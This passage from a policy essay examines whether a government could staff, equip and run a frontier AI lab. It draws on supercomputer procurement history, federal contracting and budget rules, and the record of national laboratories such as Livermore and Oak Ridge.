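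The institute tests models that companies have already built. It can do this well without knowing how to build a better one, which is a frontier lab's main job. Its staff also don't have to outperform their former colleagues at OpenAI or Google. The institute operates on a much smaller scale, too. The annual value of the offer to Deitke would have taken about 70% of its yearly budget.

Its ability to keep people is harder to judge. Even its first staff could have worked there for only about three and a half years by December 2026, and many joined later. A testing body can also tolerate a good deal of turnover, because it is easier to write down how to run a test than how to choose a lab's next experiment.

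### Mission and turnover

Hallard's account of researchers' motives helps explain how the institute could hire people for so little. Many core researchers at the labs already have tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so another million matters less to them than the mission, their reputation and interesting problems. OpenAI attracted leading people when it was a non-profit that at first offered them little chance of getting rich. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety, even though leaving looked like a poor financial decision at the time.

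Someone who no longer needs a salary might accept $197,200 to work on a public project they believe in. But they can also afford to leave as soon as the project changes, and some would resign after a forced takeover. So the lab's purpose affects whom it can hire. A public model for science might appeal to researchers who would refuse to build weapons, while a secret military lab might attract some who find consumer products trivial. The British institute succeeded in recruiting for safety research, but a state can't assume that either of these projects would recruit as well.

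Wealthy recruits may have much of their money in shares of the labs they left, and federal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from taking part in decisions that affect their own investments. Some would have to either sell shares they expect to rise or stay out of decisions the state hired them to help make.

Lockwood thinks higher pay alone won't keep people in government, and he is more pessimistic in his later notes. There he advises government to "give up" on keeping everyone and plan for constant turnover. Supercomputing centres already do this. When they install a new machine, they hire young researchers who later move to industry. He also recommends sabbaticals and joint appointments with outside employers. He doubts that shorter hours attract people much, since highly motivated people overwork wherever they are.

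Planning for turnover suits a computing centre better than a frontier lab. If a lab depended on 200 researchers, the figure Hallard uses as an example, and each stayed for two years, it would have to replace 100 every year, and its researchers would have been there for about one year on average. With four-year terms, the longest the Digital Service's hiring authority allowed, it would have to replace 50 a year. Each researcher who leaves takes some unwritten knowledge about which experiments to trust. Joint appointments might reduce the loss, but a private lab would have little reason to share its best people with a state-owned rival.

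### Could AI replace the missing researchers?

All of this assumes a lab needs roughly the kind of staff it has now. The AI commentator Andrew Curran, answering Cowen's June 2026 post "Sometimes it is hard to solve for the equilibrium", said that automated researchers would let a government run the labs without today's staff. If he is right, the state could avoid most of the competition for people.

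In September Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this estimate. People led about three-quarters of the work and supervised the part that Claude led. The company may still need more than three-quarters of its researchers, since supervising takes time and the remaining work may be the hardest.

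The six-month rise in Claude's share favours Curran more than the share itself does. Another rise of the same size would take it to about half by February 2027. Other measures have moved quickly too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the published research in one test in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test 15 months later. But reproducing a finished study is easier than deciding which study to do next, and that decision may be the last part of the job to be automated.

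Curran's argument is much stronger for a government that takes over a leading lab than for one that starts a new lab. After a takeover, the government would own the lab's models, including any unreleased ones, and could use them as automated researchers. A new lab would have to rent AI from the companies it was trying to match, and they could keep their best models for themselves.

Automation would not remove the competition for researchers either. As long as human judgement adds something, a private lab with the same AI and better researchers will stay ahead. A state might need only 50 exceptional people instead of 200, which would make an exemption from the pay rules easier to defend, but each would be more valuable and rivals would bid more for them. The British institute's example suggests that a government can at least recruit people able to check what AI systems have done. If human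 judgement eventually stopped adding anything, whoever could run the most automated researchers would have the advantage, and the state would need chips and electricity more than staff.

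## Could a state buy and run the computers?

Buying chips and electricity is a different task from building software. A buyer can specify a supercomputer's speed, memory and power use in numbers and run a standard test when it arrives, whereas an agency often learns whether a benefits system works only after people depend on it. The hard parts are paying for the machine, housing it, powering it and getting the chips. Governments have more experience with this kind of purchase than their software record suggests. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, acquired 13 major supercomputers between 1996 and 2021, according to GAO's audit of its next purchase, *High-Performance Computing* (2021).

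### Three public machines

The department's most powerful computers are El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore in California, Frontier at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Aurora at Argonne, near Chicago. TOP500 (2026), a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers, placed them second, third and fourth in the world in June 2026, behind LineShine in Shenzhen, China. Each of the three can do more than a billion billion calculations a second (one exaflop). Contractors operate all three laboratories.

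| | Frontier | Aurora | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announced price | Over $600 million | $200 million, later over $500 million | $600 million |
| Plan | Delivery in July 2021, open to users in January 2023 | Delivery in 2018, later changed to 2021 | Unclassified use by September 2023, classified use by March 2024 |
| Outcome | Delivery in October 2021, fully open in April 2023 | Open to researchers in January 2025 | Fastest in the world in November 2024, dedicated in January 2025 |
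| Speed on the standard test | 1.35 exaflops | 1.01 exaflops | 1.81 exaflops |
| Power during the test | 24.6 megawatts | 38.7 megawatts | 29.7 megawatts |

Frontier came closest to its plan. The Department of Energy announced the contract in 2019 and expected the machine in 2021. In May 2021, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The Journey to Frontier*, the factory's managers showed the laboratory a list of 150 parts they couldn't find. Ten buyers then searched the world for them. The last cabinet arrived three months late. The assembled machine kept crashing, so about 50 engineers and other experts worked 16-hour shifts, seven days a week, until it passed one exaflop in May 2022.

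In 2018 or 2019, managers chose January 1, 2023 as the date to open the Frontier supercomputer to users, according to insideHPC's *Frontier Testing and Tuning Problems Downplayed by Oak Ridge* (2022). Oak Ridge National Laboratory opened it fully in April 2023. A three-month delay on a plan made years earlier is a good result, especially for the first machine of its kind and with a pandemic in between.

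El Capitan was further behind schedule. NNSA (2024) announced that it had become the world's fastest computer on November 18, 2024, 14 months after the planned date for unclassified use. Axios' *Up close with the world's largest supercomputer* (2025) describes its dedication, which came ten months after the planned start of classified work. But its theoretical peak was 2.8 exaflops, and NNSA's contract had required only that it exceed 1.5.

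GAO's auditors found that NNSA had chosen a supercomputer before comparing the alternatives, and that the contractor managing the purchase had done the comparison itself, against agency policy. The contract was better managed, with a capped price, payments tied to 105 milestones and a right to cancel before the full build. NNSA also left some design choices until after signing so that it could use newer technology, and in July 2020 it negotiated much higher performance for the same price. A software agency can't make such changes as easily if it fixes every requirement at the start.

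### Aurora's missing chips

The original plan for Aurora called for up to 50,000 nodes built around Knights Hill, a processor that Intel was still developing, The Next Platform reports. The computer was due in 2018 and would have run at 0.18 exaflops. Intel cancelled the chip. The partners then extended the contract by three years and raised the target to one exaflop, more than five times the original speed, according to Data Center Dynamics.

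The new version relied on new Intel graphics chips, a type of processor also used to train AI models. The department hoped that American-made chips would help it compete with China, and Intel promised to make three kinds of chips for Aurora in Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico, Deccan Herald reports. In July 2020, Intel disclosed problems with its latest manufacturing process that would delay the graphics chip by at least a year. A senior official told reporters that Frontier, which used chips from Intel's rival AMD, would now come first, according to Data Center Dynamics. Researchers got access to Aurora and its 63,744 graphics chips in January 2025, according to insideHPC's *Argonne Releases Aurora Exascale Supercomputer to Researchers*.

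Frontier took 18 months from delivery to full opening. If the second version of Aurora had arrived in mid-2021 and taken as long, it would have opened around the start of 2023, so it was about two years late.

Intel, the supplier, caused most of the delay, since both slips began when one of its chips wasn't ready on time. The first redesign may have had other causes too. The Next Platform relayed speculation that scientists' needs had changed, or that the department wanted to escape unexpectedly high costs. The department was also responsible, because it ordered a machine built around an unfinished chip, then did so again with the same company after the first one fell through. It had an earlier warning, since Intel had cancelled a chip that Oak Ridge was counting on for Titan, one of Frontier's predecessors.

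But the department had spread its orders across suppliers, so Intel's problems delayed only one of the three machines. A state AI lab could avoid most of this risk by buying chips already in mass production.

### How far the record goes

Frontier and El Capitan show no sign of the doubled budgets that are fairly common in government software. Aurora's price did more than double. The Energy Department announced a $200 million contract for the original machine in 2015, and Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *U.S. Department of Energy and Intel to deliver first exascale supercomputer* values the contract for the redesigned one at more than $500 million. The redesigned machine was to be more than five times as fast, so the increase isn't simply an overrun. These prices are rounded public figures and leave out a lot of the spending. The department committed $2.2 billion to exascale computing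 between the 2016 and 2020 fiscal years, according to *High-Performance Computing*, GAO's separate review of the national strategy.

Flagship machines also give too favorable a picture of government computing. NASA's inspector general found that inadequate computers were delaying missions, and one flagship system had 18,000 ordinary processors but only 48 graphics chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *NASA's old supercomputers are causing mission delays*.

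NNSA has done far worse with buildings than with computers. Breaking Defense (2026) reports a GAO finding that costs and delays on NNSA construction projects had more than doubled since 2023. GAO also found that, of 12 major projects without an approved budget and schedule, eight were on hold, changing their designs, having trouble with them or working out the consequences. Nuclear facilities are harder to build than data centres, but a large AI data centre is mostly a construction and power project, so NNSA's record with buildings matters more as the site gets bigger.

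### The gap with private data centres

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates the IT power of the biggest sites, meaning how much electricity their computing hardware can draw. In September 2026 the leader was SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts. Compared with the three public machines together, that gives

946 / (24.6 + 38.7 + 29.7) = 946 / 93.0 ≈ 10.2

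One private site therefore had about ten times as much electrical power as the Energy Department's three best computers combined, and 32 times as much as El Capitan. By November, Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site had overtaken the first site, with 1,037 megawatts.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, which would put the ratio between roughly 7 and 14. The public figures are also for power drawn during a test, which is below the machines' peak. Lockwood lists El Capitan's peak as 34.8 megawatts, against 30 on the test. If the other two machines' peaks are higher by a similar proportion, the ratio falls to just under nine. LineShine, the Chinese machine at the top of the ranking, drew only 42 megawatts, so the gap is not limited to the United States.

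Garicano and Grimm say Meta will spend $125 billion on chips in 2026, which is more than the roughly $100 billion a year that the federal government spends on all its IT. At that rate, Meta would spend more than the price of El Capitan in two days. A rich state could find the money, but its supercomputer budgets are not evidence that it would.

Speed may be a bigger obstacle than size. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Oak Ridge's Frontier supercomputer took 47 months from contract to full opening. At that rate of doubling, capacity would grow about 105-fold in 47 months (2^(47/7)). If a state signed a contract for a machine equal to the largest private site and took as long as Oak Ridge did, the machine would open with about 1% of the capacity of the largest site by then.

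### One machine for many sciences

Public supercomputers are slow to arrive partly because, unlike a frontier AI lab's clusters, they have to serve many separate research projects. Frontier opened to more than 1,200 users, and scientists from around the world submit proposals to compete for time on it. Aurora started with over 70 projects, on subjects from blood circulation to exploding stars. A frontier AI lab can give a large cluster to one training run for weeks, but doing this on a shared machine would mean turning away hundreds of scientists who had won time on it.

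The hardware also differs, because simulations often need numbers with many digits, while AI training can use rougher arithmetic, which suitable chips do much faster. *Китай по-прежнему лидирует в рейтинге Top500* (2026), a Russian trade article in Открытые системы, reports that El Capitan reaches 16.7 exaflops on a test that allows rougher arithmetic, about nine times its standard score. These machines can therefore train AI models, and Argonne wants to use Aurora for language models for science. But they may need changes first, as the Swiss team behind Apertus found with its Alps computer.

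Public laboratories also plan much further ahead. DOE Office of Science's *ASCAC Projects Prioritization Charge* (2023) schedules Argonne's next machine to run from mid-2029 to mid-2034 and sets 2034 as the target for completing its successor. This schedule leaves the choice of chips open, but it requires one generation of hardware to serve for about five years. An AI lab with a five-year-old cluster would be competing against labs whose chips are several generations newer.

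The Energy Department has tried a quicker method with Lux, an AI machine at Oak Ridge. AMD leads the project and uses Oracle's cloud infrastructure, according to Technology Magazine's *AMD and HPE Power DOE's $1bn AI Supercomputer Push*. Electronics360 describes Lux, then due in early 2026, as an effort to shorten the usual multi-year cycle. By November it ranked 14th in the world (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). A public buyer can apparently move faster by relying on a cloud company and existing chips, though Lux is not a test of this approach at a site thirty times the size of El Capitan.

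### Land, power and money

A state has some advantages no company can match. It owns land, and in the United States federal property is largely exempt from local zoning, although environmental reviews and grid connections still take time. Lockwood notes that in July 2025 the Energy Department picked four of its sites where companies could build AI data centres and power plants. The federal government also owns the Tennessee Valley Authority, which generates electricity for the region around Oak Ridge.

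The Defense Production Act lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers'. The builders of the Frontier supercomputer used it, along with advance orders, to speed up delivery of most of the processors. But bolts, gaskets and voltage regulators had run short everywhere, and those shortages nearly stopped the project.

The Frontier supercomputer needed under 40,000 graphics chips, whereas a state lab that used priority orders to claim several hundred thousand would mostly be taking them from other American labs. This might not matter in a merged national project like Aschenbrenner's, but a public lab meant to compete with private ones would be holding its rivals back in order to catch up.

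Chips are also the hardest resource for a state to create for itself, and a government with plenty of land, money and construction experience can still lack the right ones. In China, Huawei's data centre at Horinger has 7% of the AI computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. LineShine, which uses Chinese processors, leads the standard ranking, but it is less than half as fast as El Capitan on the test that uses lower-precision arithmetic.

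A short delay can cancel out the savings from cheap borrowing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a data centre needs $50 billion of chips that last five years, and that a state borrows at 4.5% while a company pays 6%. The state saves $750 million in interest in the first year. But the chips lose $10 billion of their value a year, or about $830 million a month, so leaving them idle for one month while waiting for a permit or a power line would cost more than the state saves in that year.

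A state's handicaps matter most during delays of that kind. Congress approves money one year at a time, and the tender for the exascale machines included a warning to bidders that future sums depended on those votes, according to Oak Ridge Today. Congress kept paying, but the sums were small by AI standards.

Lockwood adds that government has to choose sites for political reasons, while companies can go wherever they find space, power and cooling. Residents who fear higher electricity bills may not be able to block a federal site through zoning, as they might a private one, but they can press a member of Congress whose vote the lab needs every year.

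Lockwood also thinks government will always feel less urgency than companies. If Frontier is late, some researchers wait six to twelve months for a better simulation, whereas companies make fortunes by being months ahead. The 16-hour shifts at Oak Ridge suggest that a public laboratory can hurry when its leaders care enough, though the staff there were trying to set a world record and had no paying customers waiting.

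### If the lab rents its computers

A state that took over an existing lab would skip the construction, but it might not get any computers. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre, for example, and Anthropic as its user. Five American cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to an Epoch AI estimate quoted in the Открытые системы article. If the lab had no data centres of its own, the state would acquire mainly rental contracts.

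Whether those contracts continue depends on the form of the takeover. If the state bought shares and the company survived, as under Sanders's plan, the contracts would normally continue, although some may let the cloud firm renegotiate or end the contract when control of the company changes. If the state instead moved the researchers into a new agency, the agency would need the cloud firms' consent to take over the contracts, or would have to negotiate new ones under government purchasing rules. A secret project might have to leave the rented sites anyway and wait for a secure one.

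Google, Microsoft and SpaceXAI rent data centres to AI labs but also compete with them by developing their own models, so they would have a reason to keep the newest chips for themselves once a contract ran out. The state could respond with priority orders, or it could take over the data centres too. Schneier and Sanders's plan for a public computing utility seems to need the second option, which would mean nationalizing part of the cloud industry along with the labs.

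A nationalized lab that lost its customers or investors would also have to pay the rent from the budget. Suppose a budget dispute froze the lab's computing capacity for a year while its rivals' capacity doubled every seven months, as fast as the largest data centre has grown. The rivals would finish the year with about 3.3 times the capacity they started with (2^(12/7)), and a lab that had started level with them would have about 30% of theirs.

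## Do public research laboratories escape the rules that slow government IT?

A frozen budget is only one of the legal constraints that can delay a government computer project. Congress created most of them for good reasons, such as stopping officials from steering contracts to their friends. National laboratories are also federally funded, but some of these constraints are looser for them. If the same could be true of a nationalized developer, the third premise of the IT argument (that whatever slows government software would also slow a state AI lab) would be much weaker.

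### Where the delays come from

Many projects first lose time to competitive procurement. The Competition in Contracting Act of 1984 requires agencies to open most contracts to every qualified bidder. Officials have to write and publish requirements, then collect and score bids, before work starts, so they often fix a system's design before any user has tried it. A losing bidder can protest to GAO, which has up to 100 days to decide, and the agency must usually pause the contract until GAO rules.

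The government is now rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the detailed rulebook for these purchases. In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to keep only the provisions required by statute or needed for sound purchasing. Agencies began using shorter text that year through temporary exceptions to the old rules, and formal rulemaking started on June 23, 2026. *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026), a law firm's alert, reports that the first four proposed rules cover 20 parts of the regulation and that eight more rules will cover the rest. The first batch includes the parts on competition and on buying IT, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within government. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, calls the overhaul the most significant change since the regulation was created more than four decades ago. But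 the duty to compete contracts and the right to protest are set by Congress in statute, so shortening the regulation does not remove them.

Annual budgets cause a longer wait. Agencies start preparing a request about 18 months before the year it covers. If the capacity of the largest AI data centre kept doubling every seven months, it would grow about sixfold in that time (2^(18/7) ≈ 5.9), so a request sized to match today's largest would be far too small when the money arrived. The money is also usually late. Congress passed all its regular spending bills on time for only four of the 50 fiscal years from 1977 to 2026. In the other years it mostly relied on stopgap laws, which hold agencies near their old level of spending and generally bar them from starting anything new. When Congress can't agree on a stopgap either, much of the government closes, as it did for 43 days from October 1, 2025.

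Each system also needs security accreditation. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 and its accompanying standards, a senior official must accept a system's security risks in writing before it goes live. Staff must first document and test the safeguards, which often takes months, and they may have to repeat much of this work after a big change. Few people would want to drop the check, because agencies hold tax returns and medical records. The process suits software that stays the same for years better than a training cluster whose engineers keep replacing their tools.

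The Paperwork Reduction Act adds another delay. An agency that wants to put the same questions to ten or more members of the public has to publish its plan for comment twice, for 60 days and then for 30, and get the budget office's approval. The process commonly takes six to nine months. An AI lab run as an ordinary agency might need this approval to survey people about its model's answers, which private labs do routinely. Auditors and inspectors also ask for records, and staff have to prepare them whether or not the project is in trouble.

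Finally, political leaders leave before large systems are ready. Presidential appointees typically stay two or three years, while the public IT projects in McKinsey's data took 3.9 years on average. A successor may want the system to do something else, or may not want it at all.

### A government laboratory with a private staff

The Department of Energy has 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one of them. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment and pays the bills. A university, a company or a partnership of the two employs the staff and manages the work. The company that runs Lawrence Livermore was created solely for that purpose. It took over in 2007 and has more than 9,000 employees, according to Traficonte's 2025 law review article, *Government Research*.

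GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2025) describes how federal officials and contractors divide decisions at the eight nuclear weapons sites, which include Livermore. Federal programme offices set the main tasks and the standards for judging them, and the contractor decides how to do the daily work. The contractor draws money directly from federal accounts instead of sending invoices, and officials check afterwards whether each cost was allowable. They also grade the contractor every year, which can affect its fee and how long it keeps the contract. In 2022 about 1,800 federal employees oversaw 59,000 contractor staff, or roughly 33 each.

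Livermore's scientists choose some of their research. Each year the director invites proposals, usually without naming a subject. Other experts, mostly from inside the laboratory, review the science, while managers check how well each idea fits the laboratory's aims. The Energy Department and NNSA must approve every project before it gets money. This programme paid for 260 projects in 2023, and Traficonte reports that it produces most of Livermore's new patents and nearly half its scientific publications. A benefits agency has no comparable freedom. But the programme runs on a yearly cycle, and an AI researcher may want to start a new experiment on the same day as the result that prompted it.

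| Source of delay | Contractor-operated laboratory | Flexible research contract ("other transaction") |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive procurement | Mostly avoids it | Avoids the standard rulebook |
| Annual budgets | Keeps them, but can usually carry money over | Keeps them |
| Security accreditation | Keeps it | Keeps it if the company runs a system for the government |
| Paperwork and audit | Keeps much of it and adds reviews of its own | Has less, and can negotiate the terms |
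| Turnover of leaders | Partly avoids it | Keeps it |

The laboratory's largest advantage is in buying. The government awards the contract to manage the whole site by competition, but the contractor then makes its own purchases under a system that officials have approved, with some subcontracts needing their consent in advance. A supplier that loses an order usually can't delay it by protesting to GAO, which it could do if an agency had placed the order. Hiring is also easier because the staff are outside the civil service, though GAO counts more than 30 kinds of personnel action that need federal review or approval.

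Laboratories get a smaller but still useful escape from budget rules. Congress lets the Energy Department keep most of its research and weapons money until it is spent, so a laboratory doesn't have to use up its funds by the end of September. Wilson thought all public managers shared that constraint. In October 2025 NNSA sent home about 1,400 federal employees because of the shutdown, while laboratories could keep operating for a time on leftover money. Congress still decides how much money the laboratories get each year.

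Security law applies to the laboratories because it covers systems that contractors run on an agency's behalf, and the weapons sites are also subject to nuclear secrecy. The laboratories do have more stable leadership. Livermore had 12 directors between its founding in 1952 and early 2021, an average of almost six years each, compared with the two or three years typical of presidential appointees.

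### Agreements outside the procurement rules

Congress has also allowed some agencies to fund research through agreements called "other transactions", which aren't ordinary contracts or grants. The phrase comes from the 1958 law that created NASA. The Federal Acquisition Regulation doesn't apply to these agreements, so the two sides can negotiate terms on intellectual property, accounting and payment. The Pentagon can use them for research and prototypes. If a prototype works and the Pentagon chose its maker competitively, it can order production without another competition.

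NASA used this kind of agreement to help SpaceX develop a rocket and capsule for delivering cargo to the space station, paying the company as it reached agreed milestones. SpaceX spent about $300 million developing the Falcon 9 rocket. Using its cost model, NASA estimated that developing the rocket itself would have cost between $1.7 billion and $4 billion, depending on how it ran the project. These estimates may be too high, and SpaceX expected to sell launches to other customers, which gave it a reason to invest and keep costs down. Still, the gap is large enough that the form of the agreement probably mattered.

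In June 2025 the Pentagon signed a prototype agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. Agreements like this let a state quickly buy access to a private lab's abilities, but they don't help it much with running a lab. A nationalized developer could use them to get chips or data from suppliers, but its own staff and budget would depend on its legal form.

### Red tape in government and industrial laboratories

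Bozeman, Reed and Scott (1992), in *Red Tape and Task Delays in Public and Private Organizations*, used data on more than 900 research organisations. Comparing research organisations with each other avoids the problem of comparing organisations that do different work, such as a tax office and a software company. The study measured red tape by how long core tasks took. Government organisations had more red tape, as did organisations in any sector with more "publicness", meaning government interaction and influence. Size made little difference. On some measures, publicness predicted delay somewhat more reliably than sector did.

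The result on publicness suggests that changing a lab's legal form may not solve the problem. A contractor-operated laboratory has private employees, but the government owns, funds and supervises it, so on this evidence we should expect it to be slower than an industrial laboratory. If the state took over an AI company's shares, the company could also slow down if officials became involved in its work, even if its staff and purchasing rules did not change.

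Bozeman and Crow, in *The environments of U.S. R&D laboratories*, analysed a survey of 966 laboratories. Grouping the laboratories by sector, as is usual, explained red tape well, but grouping them by their mix of political and market influence explained more about their scientific and technical output than sector did. So a laboratory's red tape and its results may depend on partly different factors.

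Some kinds of delay may do more harm than others. *Red tape and technology transfer in US government laboratories* (1991) uses questionnaires from the directors of 276 federal and state laboratories. Laboratories whose directors perceived less red tape had more success in getting other organisations to adopt their technology. Laboratories that could get project funding and low-cost equipment with little delay had greater commercial impact. In October 2025 the federal government raised the general limit for simplified purchases from $250,000 to $350,000, which should help with buying equipment. The new limit is high enough for many instruments but far below the price of an AI cluster.

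These data are more than 30 years old and show only correlations. A scandal may bring a laboratory both closer supervision and worse results, and directors may blame paperwork when there is little demand for their inventions. In *Bureaucratization in Academic Research Policy*, Bozeman and Jung describe a steady growth in rules at universities, too, over the careers of senior researchers, though they consider many of the rules useful and even vital.

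### What the country gets for its research money

Slow organisations can still produce valuable research. Supporters of public science often cite an estimate that government-funded research and development accounts for about a quarter of the growth in American business productivity since the Second World War. Lockwood, who does not support government AI labs, also quotes it. The estimate comes from an earlier version of *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023). In the December 2025 version, Fieldhouse and Mertens put the share at about one-fifth and attribute it to nondefence research.

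Such an estimate is difficult because governments may spend more on science when the economy is already doing well. Fieldhouse and Mertens therefore classified the major changes in five agencies' research budgets and looked for ones that were largely unexpected and had no obvious link to other causes of growth. Using data from 1948 to 2021, they followed productivity, meaning output beyond what extra labour and capital can explain, for up to 15 years after each change. A change that raised the government's stock of research by 1% eventually raised productivity by about 0.2%, and the effect was clearest after eight to 15 years.

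Some of that gain was indirect, because states and cities also built more schools, roads and power systems. With those removed, a 1% larger stock of nondefence research raises productivity by about 0.06%. The stock averaged 3.9% of national income over the period, which allows a rough check on the rate of return:

return ≈ 0.06 / 0.039 ≈ 1.5

An extra dollar of research capital adds about $1.50 to output every year, within the 140% to 210% annual return that Fieldhouse and Mertens report. This is far more than most investments earn. Clancy explains in *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth* that a national estimate is useful because studies of single programmes may have picked unusually good ones. Fieldhouse and Mertens also cite the economist Arnaud Dyèvre, who also found large gains using data on firms and patents.

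But the estimate measures the returns to funding, and private companies, universities and contractor-run centres did most of the extra work, so it can't show that government is good at running laboratories. For defence research, which includes Livermore's weapons programme, the results were too imprecise to support a conclusion. The gains also come largely from other people using the knowledge. A public lab that published its methods might do a lot of good this way over 15 years, but it would also help its competitors, so a lab trying to stay ahead would have to limit what it published.

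### The laser that was seven years late

The National Ignition Facility at Livermore is a good test of whether one organisation can be bad at delivering projects and good at research. It is a laser the size of a stadium. Its 192 beams heat a small metal cylinder, which gives off X-rays that crush a capsule of hydrogen fuel until the atoms fuse. "Ignition" means getting more energy from the fusion than the laser delivered. Physicists wanted ignition partly to study nuclear weapons without detonating them.

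| | Cost, including research | Completion | First ignition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in 1995 | $2.07 billion | 2002 | 2003 |
| GAO's estimate in 2000 | $3.89 billion | 2008 | 2010 |
| What happened | $3.5 billion | 2009 | 2022 |

The first two rows come from GAO's *National Ignition Facility* (2000). The final cost comes from Physics Today's *GAO uncovers more cost overruns and delays at National Ignition Facility* (2010) and may exclude some research that GAO had counted. The project cost about 69% more than first planned and took 14 years instead of seven. According to Physics Today, the programme of experiments was expected to cost another $2 billion by 2012, 25% more than planned.

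GAO's 2000 explanation for NIF's delays and cost overruns resembles the explanations for Healthcare.gov's problems. Livermore had proposed too small a budget with too little in reserve, and the Energy Department had approved it. The project manager had little experience with large projects and no control over the separately funded laser research that the project depended on. The head of the laser programme kept assuring everyone that the work was on time and on budget, even as staff briefed him on serious problems. An Energy Department task force wrote that "No one gets a passing grade on NIF management," according to AIP's *Reports Blame Mismanagement for NIF Delay and Cost Overruns* (2000).

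The project had a technical problem as well as a management one. The laboratory had promised a date and a price, but in 2000 nobody knew how to make lenses that could survive the laser at full power. Good planning would not have settled that in advance.

The first ignition campaign ended in 2012 without success. On December 5, 2022, a shot that delivered 2.05 megajoules of laser energy produced 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy, and the government announced the result eight days later. TechSpot reports a yield of 3.88 megajoules in July 2023. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) gives the record as 8.6 megajoules, from April 2025, or 4.13 times the energy the laser delivered. The laser draws roughly 300 megajoules from the grid for each shot, so the facility still uses far more energy than it produces. Because of wear, the laboratory has since had to limit the laser to 1.9 megajoules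 while it refurbishes the optics.

So the same laboratory managed a project badly and then achieved something no other laboratory had. A database of cost overruns would leave out that achievement. But Livermore needed 13 years after finishing the machine to succeed, and it had that long because Congress kept funding it and no competitor was close. An AI cluster would be obsolete for most of such a period.

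NASA's James Webb Space Telescope followed much the same course under a different arrangement. Civil servants managed the project and Northrop Grumman was the main contractor. In 2009 NASA committed to a cost of $4.96 billion and a launch in June 2014. An outside panel reported the next year that the budget had been unrealistic from the start, although the engineering was in good shape. NASA revised the plan twice. During the later delays, technicians damaged thruster valves with the wrong solvent, and fasteners came loose from the sunshield's cover in a test. The telescope launched on December 25, 2021, seven and a half years late, at a cost of $9.7 billion, almost twice the 2009 figure. It has performed better than NASA required, and the launch was so accurate that the telescope should have fuel for more than 20 years instead of the planned five to ten.

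Congress allowed these two projects to finish, so they don't show that late public science is always worth the wait. It cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator in Texas, in 1993 after spending around $2 billion. The project's estimated cost had risen from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion. Physicists discovered the Higgs boson, one of the particles the collider might have found, at the European laboratory CERN in 2012.

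GAO has kept the Energy Department's oversight of contractors on its High Risk List since 1990 (GAO 2026). In January 2009, it narrowed the listing to NNSA and the office that cleans up nuclear sites, because the department's Office of Science had improved. Contractors also run the Office of Science's laboratories, including Oak Ridge, where the Frontier supercomputer opened only three months late. Contractor operation alone therefore can't explain NNSA's poor record, and it doesn't guarantee a good one. NNSA's nuclear buildings are harder projects, but poor management has also contributed to its problems. As of December 2025, NNSA had not fully addressed eight of 21 recommendations on its major projects, according to GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise*.

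### Laboratories that slowed down

Some of the sharpest criticism of the weapons laboratories comes from NNSA, the agency that oversees them. In 2022 an NNSA team interviewed about 250 people, mostly current and former officials and contractor representatives. According to GAO's summary of the team's report, a belief that staff must eliminate risks rather than manage them had spread through headquarters, field offices and the laboratories. Plans went through several time-consuming rounds of review that seldom changed much. Headquarters kept asking for more data and briefings. The contractor's leaders were preoccupied for about two years with preparing for a new management contract and then adjusting to it.

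The team also found "tremendous" problems in attracting and keeping staff, which it partly blamed on federal controls over contractors' pay. About 40% of the laboratories' workforce had less than five years' experience in the nuclear weapons complex, and the team thought this was one reason the laboratories had forgotten how to manage risk. It proposed setting deadlines for headquarters approvals and treating requests as approved if headquarters didn't respond in time.

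People have an obvious reason to complain about being supervised, and interviews can't measure how many weeks of delay the reviews cause. But at least 12 of the team's 18 recommendations closely resembled those of earlier outside reviews, so the complaint is old and earlier efforts hadn't fixed the problem. By September 2024, NNSA said it had carried out 11 of the 15 reforms it drew from the report. GAO found that most of the plans it examined lacked clear goals or data, so it is hard to know whether anything got faster. It also worried that looser controls could let in fraud and waste.

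Los Alamos is an extreme example. In July 2004 its director halted almost all work after staff reported two classified computer disks missing. Parts of the laboratory stayed closed for months, and the highest estimates of the cost were about $370 million. Investigators eventually concluded that the disks had never existed and that the report resulted from an inventory error.

Lockwood complains of "the excess oversight and process that erodes their agility" at the laboratories, and he thinks absorbing them into the federal government would make the problem worse. Schneier and Sanders want to turn OpenAI and Anthropic into something like national laboratories, partly because Congress could oversee them more rigorously than investors do. The same institution can't have both the lighter oversight Lockwood wants and the stricter oversight Schneier and Sanders want. A public lab that took months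 to approve a training run might be more accountable, but it would probably no longer be a frontier lab.

The ignition facility suggests, though, that adding reviews doesn't always improve oversight. Federal staff received monthly and quarterly progress reports on it and appraised the laboratory's performance each year, but they didn't discover the overrun until more than six months after people at Livermore had documented it. GAO blamed the lack of effective independent reviews. One outside expert with access to the laser programme's own figures might have helped more than all those reports. A state that took over an AI lab could therefore give a few capable inspectors full access, while leaving staff free to start experiments without permission.

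### Work with deadlines measured in weeks

The best precedent for very fast work comes from medicine. In January 2020 a team at the National Institutes of Health's Vaccine Research Center received the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus. Traficonte describes how Barney Graham, Kizzmekia Corbett and their colleagues identified the part of the virus that a vaccine should imitate and paired it with Moderna's mRNA technology. The researchers and Moderna settled the design within days of the sequence's publication, and the first volunteer received a dose on March 16, about nine weeks later.

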